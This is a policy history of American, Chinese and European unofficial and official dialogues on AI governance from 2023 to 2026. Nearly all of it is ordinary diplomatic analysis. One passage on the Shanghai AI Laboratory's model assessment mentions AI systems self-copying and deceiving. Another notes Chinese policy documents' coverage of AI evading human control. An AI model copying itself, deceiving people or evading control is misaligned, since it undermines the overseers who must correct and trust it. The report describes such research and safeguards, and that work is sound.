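### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. China had never said this before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

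The same words appear in the American readout and in the English version of the Chinese one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), so officials had almost certainly agreed on them in advance. In the White House version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety, and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese version omits both points and, apart from the shared words, keeps only the less controversial language about international cooperation and using AI for good.

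The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, and a president with ten minutes to decide accepted the advice, a human would still have made the decision and neither country would have broken its promise. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, had already gone further by requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use as well as carrying it out. The Lima statement also does not define control or give either country a way to check what the other is doing.

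Sullivan also made only modest claims for the nuclear statement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he told reporters that nobody had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start.

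### Shanahan's claim

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told NPR in September 2026 that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in unofficial (Track 2) talks on the same subject. Shanahan has taken part in such talks on military AI, so he knows what the experts discussed. But he had left the Pentagon well before the negotiations, and he has an interest in the reputation of the unofficial talks.

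It is true that experts had been discussing the question for years, and that the Brookings-Tsinghua participants had agreed on the principle months before the leaders endorsed it. But the same principle had also been moving through the US government:

- In 2020 the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, urged a government commission on AI to support human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. The commission did so in its final report.
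- In 2022 the Biden administration put a human "in the loop" into its Nuclear Posture Review.
- In June 2023 Sullivan suggested that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France adopt the principle together.
- In early 2024 the Brookings-Tsinghua participants reached their agreement.
- By May 2024 the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject.
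- In September 2024 China declined to sign a text from an international meeting in Seoul that covered human control of nuclear weapons.
- In November 2024 Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement.

The experts' agreement resembles the Lima statement in substance, but no distinctive phrase from it appears in the readouts. "Human control" is a common term in debates about weapons, and the Arms Control Association's description of its 2020 advice is at least as close to the final wording as the experts' agreement is. The association says its advice influenced the Nuclear Posture Review through the commission's report. This is another claim by an interested party, but if it is right, outside experts helped shape the American position through a consultation in the United States that did not depend on talks with China.

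Washington had therefore adopted the principle before the Brookings-Tsinghua group is known to have agreed on it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed it to the other nuclear powers as one of several possible steps, alongside advance notice of missile launches and crisis communication channels. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described the speech as a plan for a global accord that would never let AI authorise the use of nuclear weapons by itself. The idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue, since Colin Kahl, who later led the American delegation, was a senior Pentagon official when the administration published its 2022 review.

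If Track 2 talks made a difference, it was probably to Beijing's position. Sullivan writes that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. He describes two obstacles. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Years of discussion with American experts might well have reduced the scepticism. A Chinese participant with military connections could have reported that the Americans were also worried about AI in their own arsenal and that the proposal was not a trick. It is hard to see how the experts could have eased any concern about splitting from Russia.

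China's refusal to sign in Seoul counts against Shanahan's claim, because the experts had already agreed by then. Two months later, China accepted the principle. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had changed, he said only that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. The most natural explanation is the setting. In Seoul China would have joined a document that many countries had negotiated, whereas in Lima Xi could make the promise as an equal of the American president, at a meeting both sides wanted to present as a success. Or China may have objected to something else in the Seoul text and never opposed the principle itself, which would have left the experts less to persuade it of.

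MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country gave up anything by making the promise. Each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's, so the officials were only bargaining over when and where to announce it. The Lima meeting offers some support for this. Xi used part of his opening remarks to criticise American export controls, got no concession on them, and agreed to the nuclear statement anyway. In Geneva, the same complaint had dominated a discussion of much broader limits on AI. But the promise took a year to negotiate, which suggests that it did have drawbacks. For Beijing these were diplomatic, in its relations with Moscow and in appearing to accept an American proposal.

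Concordia AI writes that the official meeting in Geneva "produced" the nuclear agreement. The subject came up there, so the meeting may have helped, but Sullivan says the negotiation was already under way. Sullivan oversaw the official bargaining and naturally stresses it. He calls Track 2 talks valuable and wants them to continue, but he does not credit them with the statement and says there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments.

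The evidence indicates that unofficial talks reached the same principle before the leaders announced it, and that they may have made it easier for China to accept. It doesn't show that the statement depended on them. On military contacts, Beran used the channel as an official and could say what she used it for, while Shanahan is judging the effect of his own talks from outside government. A Chinese official's account of what happened between Seoul and Lima would be more useful than further American testimonials.

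## American and Chinese experts without official AI talks, 2025 to early 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's final statement and the United States did not. The two governments did not agree to resume talks on AI until May 2026, but experts kept meeting. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West in 2024 and 12 two years later, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

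A participant in some of these talks described them in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026). The two sides' priorities had changed little since the expert talks before the 2024 Geneva meeting. The Americans still mostly wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control, while the Chinese were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

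Some of the American proposals were specific, including joint work on biosecurity assessments, limits on what AI agents may do without permission, and a "killing switch" built into frontier models. Some Chinese experts worried that foreign testers could use access to a model's weights and code to collect intelligence. Promises that can't be checked by inspecting the model avoid this problem but are hard to enforce.

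### A network instead of an institute

China also lacked an obvious counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. The American institute organised a meeting of such bodies in San Francisco in 2024 and did not invite China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted Beijing's answer, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a bid for a seat at the table. Eight institutions launched the association at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025:

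- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

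The Center for Information Industry Development has little connection with AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the center may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry. The association's leading figures were already familiar to Western experts. Andrew Yao had helped found IDAIS, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, had signed some of its statements. Fu Ying became the association's main public advocate, although its website did not list her.

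The Chinese government chose a network after several groups had competed to become the national AI safety institute. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues conclude that a coalition spared the government from choosing among the competing groups. It also let China take part in international discussions without creating a regulator that might slow its developers. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes as networks.

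Fu gave a more diplomatic explanation in Paris, saying that many ministries, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety and that a network let all of them participate (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). Both explanations could be true, since a network that includes the competitors avoids a choice between them. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a network.

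### What the association can do

A foreign institute could not simply arrange a joint test with the association. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

The association could, however, direct foreign visitors to members that do test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an assessment of 18 models for dangers such as self-copying, deception and help with biological weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, a testing tool from the British institute, so a British researcher would have recognized some of its methods. But the association appears to have no power to make a company submit a model for testing or delay its release.

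The association's standing with the government was also unclear. Fu said in Paris that it had official support, but no serving official confirmed this publicly until July. Huo Fupeng, of China's economic planning commission, then did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. His statement made the association a more credible contact for foreign governments, but he did not say which ministry, if any, would act on what they told it.

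The association had organised the session where Huo spoke, which was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. There it released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. The companies promised for the first time to take part in international dialogues on AI safety. The large Chinese developers had not joined the Geneva company talks of 2023. The new text also dropped an earlier reference to research on AI agents. A website for the commitments listed five new companies alongside the original 17, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. The website may have carried over the earlier names. Its summaries of what companies had done were too general to show whether any of them had kept their promises.

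Several unofficial groups, including IDAIS, used the conference to meet. Tsinghua, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its topic was close to the purpose of the incident channel that the two governments agreed on 14 months later. But the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, and no published account connects it with the negotiations.

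The association was still holding meetings a year later. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 with more than 70 participants, including members of American and British delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests, and participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards. The agenda still included what role safety institutes should play.

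Singer and colleagues think the association's members may be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025, only two months after the association's launch, the Politburo (the Party's top 24 officials) held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, was a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. Individual members probably had the leaders' attention through older connections, but there is little evidence that the association itself changed policy.

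### The October 2025 agreement

The National Committee's digital-economy dialogue in Beijing, the earlier example of Track 2 talks, shows what such talks can produce when officials are not meeting. The two delegations began with the trade conflict, and each admitted a weakness that official negotiators would have had reason to hide. The Americans acknowledged that China's limits on rare-earth exports were hurting the US semiconductor and defence industries, and the Chinese accepted that their own producers could lose customers because of those limits.

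The delegates then turned to AI. Besides a ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres and critical infrastructure, official talks on compatible testing methods, and a dialogue between laboratories on loss of control, they recommended that the two countries:

- support the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, promote red lines at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
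- consider joint research in less sensitive fields such as health care, biotechnology and green technology
- discuss rules for training data, including copyright and the use of synthetic data, which computers generate

Compatible testing is probably the most practical of these proposals. Washington and Beijing could keep different rules about which models are safe enough to release, but an American laboratory could still repeat a Chinese test of, for example, a model's hacking ability and compare the results. The delegates thought this more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Their proposal on biotechnology is harder to understand because they called the field less sensitive, while the same text lists biological risks among the main American concerns about AI security.

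The text is unsigned. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists eight Americans and 16 Chinese as delegation members, none of whom could commit a government. Some had useful connections. Xiao Qian, of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, attended with a colleague from the Tsinghua institute that had co-hosted the association's launch in Paris. The delegation's semiconductor representative came from an industry body coordinated by another of the association's founding members. The delegates recommended a dialogue between AI laboratories, but nobody on either list worked for a leading AI developer.

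The delegates also wanted more technical experts in government delegations, which would address a common American complaint about Geneva. They asked both governments to connect Track 2 work formally to official talks in 2026 and described Track 2 as often "the only functioning venue" for serious discussion. That was largely true of AI safety at the time, though organisers of a dialogue have an interest in saying so.

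Official statements from May 2026 reflect little of what the delegates agreed. The governments did agree to hold talks on AI, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a subject the delegates' AI recommendations did not cover. Neither government mentioned the delegates' most distinctive proposal, a ban on attacking data centres.

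### Comparing policies on paper

Researchers who were not in these meetings looked for common ground in documents. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read them in the original languages, extracted 430 passages and sorted these by the risk or governance method they addressed. Two of the researchers independently judged the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country said to its own public.

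The strongest agreement was on fairly ordinary matters. Both countries wanted AI systems to work reliably, wanted users to know more about them, and favoured consulting companies and outside experts. They also saw uses for AI in making other systems safer. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as data and computing power. Many of the subjects most relevant to frontier AI fell in between, because the two countries used similar terms for rather different policies:

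| Subject | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological dangers | Does AI make it easier to build a weapon? | Does the model produce forbidden content? |
| Outside audits | A desirable independent check | An option for companies that cannot do their own tests |
| Registration | Depends mainly on the computing power used in training | Depends on a service's ability to influence or mobilise the public |

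CAICT, for example, tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass by refusing to name a few banned substances and still help a skilled user with a difficult step in making a weapon. American and Chinese officials might therefore agree to test for chemical risks but run different tests. The Chinese documents also covered AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control in much less detail.

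Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways to keep dangerous models from non-state actors. Standards bodies could work on the reliability of commercial products, and companies could cooperate on marking AI-generated content, perhaps by admitting Chinese firms to an existing industry coalition. Track 2 groups would discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI, or compare how registration works in practice.

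The comparison is limited partly because nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, while 161 of the 189 American ones came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. Oxford Martin AIGI published its summary of the study on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked that order. The researchers argue that some American policy continued from one president to the next, for example on chip controls and technical standards, but the passages about dangerous capabilities relied heavily on the revoked order. Their first recommendation was to strengthen an official dialogue that had already stalled. They also acknowledge that agreement on a subject doesn't make it the most useful one to discuss.

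### Money, risk and a missing audience

Lack of money does not seem to have ended any major dialogue in this period. Private foundations paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, this funding kept the talks independent of relations between the governments. The Pentagon's nuclear dialogue, by contrast, had ended when its official sponsor withdrew. But private funding left the AI talks dependent on a few donors and gave no government office a reason to defend them or use their results.

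Political risk was a more obvious problem. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of the association's founding members, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with and technology transfers to foreign organisations that Washington considers a security risk. The listing does not forbid conversation, but an American researcher who explains a testing method to someone from BAAI may not know whether that counts as technology transfer. AI Frontiers predicted that the listing would discourage contact, but gave no example of a cancelled meeting. Members of Congress had also proposed limits on joint AI research with China, and the October delegates complained about visa denials for Chinese scholars.

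Some Chinese experts were also cautious. They told Geopolitechs that a future US administration or Congress could abandon an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply.

Washington's lack of interest was probably the greatest weakness. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. This did not rule out bilateral talks with China, but those made no visible progress either. Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI when he met Trump in South Korea the following month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject.

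Foreign experts had better access in China. In July 2025 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Andrew Yao joined them. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms, so they show that the experts had access but not whether they had influence. Chinese experts found some interest in the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, another of the association's leading scientists, to discuss AI safety and cooperation. Unlike the House members who took up the seismologists' cause in 1986, Sanders had no specific measure for the experts to support.

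### Calls to resume official talks

In one of the clearest public appeals for official talks, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told an audience at Davos on 21 January 2026 that China and the United States should "re-establish government-to-government and people-to-people talks" on regulating AI (Zhao 2026, in *Panelists*). Senator Christopher Coons, on the same panel, called AI the most pressing security issue between the two countries and said their militaries had too few ways to communicate. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

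Neither Chinese speaker took much political risk. A year before Zhao spoke, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, had warned against reckless competition in AI at the same forum, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Xi's remark to Trump had also signalled interest. Zhao and Fu publicly asked for something their government already seemed willing to consider, so their appeals are better evidence of Beijing's position than of independent pressure on it.

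The experts were closer to the later official agenda when they discussed criminals and terrorists. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan University researcher who attended several side events in Munich, reports in *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (2026) that European and American experts were increasingly worried about such groups misusing advanced AI. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams discussed the same problem in Munich that week, according to Tsinghua CISS, and a year earlier Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended that governments take it up. Bessent named it as the purpose of official talks in May. By then Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, which Geopolitechs considers a major reason for Washington's change of mind. The experts may have helped officials think about the problem, but Mythos gave officials a more immediate reason to act.

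One last unofficial visit came too late to have put AI on the summit agenda. A group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and concluded after six days in China that there was a basis for structured talks, according to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*. On 24 April, while the group was still in China, a US Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI.

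## European and British channels with China, 2019 to 2026

European institutions have their own contacts with China on AI. Some, such as the IDAIS meetings near Oxford, in Venice and in London, also include Americans, while others involve only European and Chinese experts. European governments have also dealt with Beijing directly. In November 2023 Britain hosted China at an international summit on AI safety, six months before American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI.

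### A draft code for military AI

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva mediation organisation, wanted to find out whether the countries with the most advanced military AI could agree on limits before such systems became too common to restrict. Some of the experts it approached had already taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and HD hoped that meeting discreetly would let them move away from public positions. For two years it brought together academics and former officials from the United States and China, along with a delegation from Europe and Latin America. According to HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the participants had worked in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law.

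The group produced a draft code, but its members endorsed it cautiously. In the *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) announced the draft, they agreed that "considering restrictions such as those" in the code could make the systems safer and conflict less likely to escalate. An expert could agree with that and still object to particular clauses. HD did not name any government that had adopted the code.

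It is also unclear how widely the draft circulated. DefenseScoop did not name the convenor of the Thailand talks, but if that group's voluntary code was HD's, the American members were well placed to pass the draft to the Pentagon.

### China's sanctions on MERICS

In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on several European politicians and on MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, in retaliation for EU measures over alleged human rights violations in Xinjiang. One of the politicians was Reinhard Bütikofer, a German Green who led the European Parliament's delegation for China. The sanctions barred him from entering the country or doing business there, according to Fakti's *China lifts sanctions against German politician* (2025).

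Such restrictions are especially harmful to an institute whose researchers need to visit China and interview people there. They probably also discouraged Chinese scholars from meeting its staff, since those scholars already needed approval for foreign contacts and had little reason to request it for a sanctioned organisation. Organisers of a European dialogue who wanted Beijing's cooperation would have found it easier to leave MERICS out, even though this excluded some of the Europeans who knew Chinese institutions best.

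In November 2021, an unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador met MERICS during a visit to Europe. Lo reports in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* that the discussions are understood to have covered walking back China's sanctions on the think tank. Because the delegation was unofficial, it could explore a concession that China's foreign ministry was unlikely to offer in public. However, the attempt was undermined by news during the visit that the EU would extend its own sanctions on China, the timing of which the delegation could not influence.

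China made its first firm concession in spring 2025, when it lifted sanctions on members of the European Parliament and their families. Bermingham's *China lifts sanctions on EU lawmakers amid transatlantic strains caused by Trump* describes this as part of an effort to draw Europe away from Washington. Beijing also hoped to revive an investment treaty that the Parliament had refused to ratify since the dispute. In July, officials told the German news agency DPA that China had lifted the sanctions on Bütikofer, who had left the Parliament the year before. Both decisions concerned politicians and do not show that Beijing has lifted the sanctions on MERICS. As a research institute, MERICS had nothing to offer China comparable to the Parliament's vote on the treaty.

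Beijing did not cut off European think tanks in general. In October 2023 the EU paid for a day of exchanges in Beijing between European and Chinese institutes. The EU's ambassador spoke, and one of the Chinese partners was the foreign ministry's think tank, according to the Center for China and Globalization's *EU & China Think Tank Exchanges in Beijing* (2023). In December 2024 German experts spent a week in Beijing and Shanghai for a Track 2 dialogue on economic security, international governance and the regulation of new technology. The group included a specialist in AI risk assessment, according to interface's *Track 2 Dialogue* (2024).

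### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain at first described its AI summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", but by September 2023 it had decided to invite China. Two senior ministers, Oliver Dowden and James Cleverly, defended the choice to the Financial Times. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned of the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security disputes that had strained relations with Beijing, as AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reports.

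The British government compromised by inviting China to only parts of the summit, according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. This did not satisfy Beijing either. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the goodwill from Cleverly's visit to Beijing that August.

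Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the invitation to China a week before the summit, arguing in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, his predecessor and fellow Conservative, wrote to ask him to reconsider. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything it agreed at such a meeting. She pointed out that Dowden himself, as digital secretary in 2020, had decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) adds that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

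Truss's objection is weakened by the fact that the summit's declaration did not require Britain to share sensitive technology with China or rely on a Chinese promise for its safety. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argues that leaving China out would not have slowed its AI development, and that global rules would mean little without Beijing's signature. It also presumes that Sunak obtained American consent before inviting China. If so, Britain had some room to act as a go-between, but only within limits that Washington accepted.

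### Unofficial contact before the summit

Several unofficial meetings took place shortly before Bletchley, but most came too late to explain the invitation. The IDAIS scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, after ministers had already defended the decision. HD and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) discussed AI governance on 24 October, a week before the summit. The first company talks in Geneva, in July, were early enough, and their organisers had briefed British officials, but neither the organisers nor the government has publicly connected those talks with the invitation.

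Outside experts had a clearer effect on the summit's agenda. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) says that staff of the Carnegie Endowment, which he then led, worked with the British government behind the scenes. They helped sketch out an AI safety institute and argued for an international scientific panel and for testing models before release, all of which became results of the summit. Cuéllar had an interest in his organisation's reputation, and many others were making similar proposals, but he names specific ideas and says what his staff did with them. However, the staff were advising Britain rather than acting as a channel to China.

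Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, took a more direct part in the summit. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, attended and gave other participants the organisation's first report on AI safety in China. Western officials who doubted that Chinese researchers worked on the subject could therefore read about their papers and meet someone who knew the authors.

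### What Chinese participation yielded

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that AI must remain under human control and that developing countries needed a greater say in its governance. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. The signatories called for an inclusive global dialogue and more research on the safety of frontier AI, but accepted no specific obligations.

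The second day was more exclusive. China said that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting, but Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. Reuters (2023) reports that the British government would not comment on individual countries' attendance. This casts doubt on Cuéllar's statement that China also joined a commitment to test models before release. He says 28 governments made that commitment, the same number that signed the declaration, so he may have treated the two agreements as one.

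The declaration made it easier for Chinese officials to discuss frontier risks with Western governments, since they could cite a text that their own government had signed. Singer (2024) writes in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit afterwards and that concern about catastrophic risks grew among Chinese experts. The praise is good evidence that Beijing valued the invitation. The growing concern is harder to attribute to Bletchley, because AI systems were improving quickly and Chinese scientists had begun to warn about them before the summit. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, also seems to have been favourably impressed by the Chinese side, judging by ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview billed as covering "surprising commonalities" in China's views on AI safety.

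### France, Britain and the EU after Bletchley

On 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris, China and France issued a joint statement on AI and global governance, one of four joint statements from the trip. It drew explicitly on the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries welcomed. They also promised to deepen their discussions on international AI governance, mainly through the UN and its cultural agency, UNESCO. China said it was willing to attend the French AI summit planned for 2025 and help prepare it.

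China kept that promise. It took part in the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed the final statement, and China's new safety association made its debut at a side event. The agreement with France therefore achieved more than the official US-China meeting held in Geneva eight days after it, which led to no joint statement. It was also much easier to reach, because France and China could both support a larger UN role and did not try to settle which AI capabilities were dangerous or who should be allowed to buy advanced chips.

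Singer hoped that Britain would attempt something more demanding. In an article published as David Lammy, the foreign secretary, began a visit to China in October 2024, Singer urged him to raise the main proposals from the scientists' statement in Venice a month earlier, including its safety assurance framework. Singer thought these would reveal little about either country's capabilities. He was more cautious about technical exchanges, which might help China build better AI, and noted that Britain could already carry out its own risk assessments. The article shows unofficial proposals entering a debate about official policy, but it was published too early to show what Lammy discussed with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister.

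European governments have also had other priorities with China. When Germany's chancellor visited Hangzhou in early 2026, his hosts displayed humanoid robots dancing and boxing. OSW (2026), a Polish institute, interprets this as an effort to make German industry more dependent on Chinese technology and to make Berlin less willing to support a tougher EU policy. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the EU spoke mostly about child safety, AI's use of energy and water, payment for creative workers and the need for independent scientific evidence. Its representative also said that recent advances had made it important to share information quickly and prepare across borders, but he did not mention China (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

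### Tsinghua's talks with European experts

The most sustained European-Chinese talks on military AI grew partly out of the US-Chinese ones. Xiao and Zhu write that Tsinghua built a team of specialists through its work with Brookings, then opened exchanges with think tanks in Europe and South-East Asia. According to CISS (2023), HD proposed a dialogue on military AI at the October 2023 meeting. HD and CISS held five rounds between 2024 and February 2026.

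Both delegations had military expertise. The second round, held online in May 2024, included people from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (CISS, 2024). They worked through peacetime scenarios at sea and on land to see how an AI system that advises commanders might lead to a conflict nobody wanted.

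At sea, such a system might mistake a civilian ship for a military one because its developers had trained it on poor data. An officer who trusted it too much, or had too little time to check, might act on the mistake. The other country might then respond in kind, since the two had no standard procedure for contacting each other about such incidents. In the scenario on land, an AI weapon caused unintended harm. The experts asked who should be accountable, which problems engineers could fix in the design, and which required rules for its users. At the third round, in Seoul in September 2024, they favoured stricter standards for identifying targets and keeping humans involved in the decision, according to CISS (2024).

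HD and CISS published the results of the first four rounds in CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), which recommends introducing confidence-building measures gradually. These are limited steps that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. Governments would begin with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and share information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents. Militaries would deliberately slow down some AI-assisted decisions to give people time to think. The recommendations are sensible but less specific than Colin Kahl's proposals from the Brookings talks, because the Chinese and European experts did not say what a country should report or to whom.

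They also advised the organisers to invite defence and foreign-policy officials as observers. Brookings and Tsinghua had already done this by 2024, so the European series probably had weaker links to governments. The Chinese side could reach officials through CISS, which does commissioned research for China's foreign and science ministries, but the organisers named no European ministry that had received or used the results.

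### Europe's part in American-Chinese talks

Americans and Chinese use Europe mainly as a convenient place to meet. Brookings and Tsinghua have held several rounds in Munich around the annual security conference, and the two governments chose Geneva for their first official AI talks. European mediators have sometimes also taken an active part in the discussions. HD got American and Chinese experts to work on a single draft code, and the British organisation Inter Mediate helps run talks on nuclear strategy. Hosting talks cannot make governments agree, however. At an international summit on military AI, the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on the technology's responsible use, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, even though China's delegate said there that weapons must always remain under human control.

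Tsinghua holds parallel talks with Europeans and Americans. CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Tsinghua's experts met the Europeans in Munich on 12 February 2025. They began a round with the Americans the next day. Some Chinese participants, including Sun Chenghao and Lu Chuanying, have been active in both series. These participants can compare American and European views and carry ideas between the two groups, but the Europeans and Americans depend on their own contacts to learn what the other group has heard.

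Incident reporting is one idea that could have reached the official US-China talks through the European ones. In Munich in February 2026, the Chinese and European experts discussed the possible dangers of AI misuse by non-state groups and how countries could monitor and report incidents, according to CISS (2026). Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel seven months later. The Tsinghua experts may have passed on something useful, but scientists and other Track 2 groups had been recommending incident reporting for some time, and no official has credited the European talks.

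Better evidence exists of European research reaching Washington directly. In 2023 the European Leadership Network, an organisation of former and serving European leaders, commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking on AI in nuclear decisions. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project, according to the network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command* (2023). American officials therefore had a European-commissioned guide to Chinese views about a year before Biden and Xi issued their nuclear statement in Lima. The funding does not prove that the negotiators used it.

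## University exchange, 1979 to 2026

A Track 2 meeting on AI usually brings together a few dozen people. Academic exchange is much larger. About 254,000 Chinese students were in the United States in the 2025/26 academic year, and thousands of researchers from both countries meet at scientific conferences. Very few of these students and researchers will advise a government, but some of the scientists who later started talks on AI safety had studied or taught in the other country. Exchange needs visas and research money, so governments can restrict it more easily than a private dialogue.

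### The science agreement

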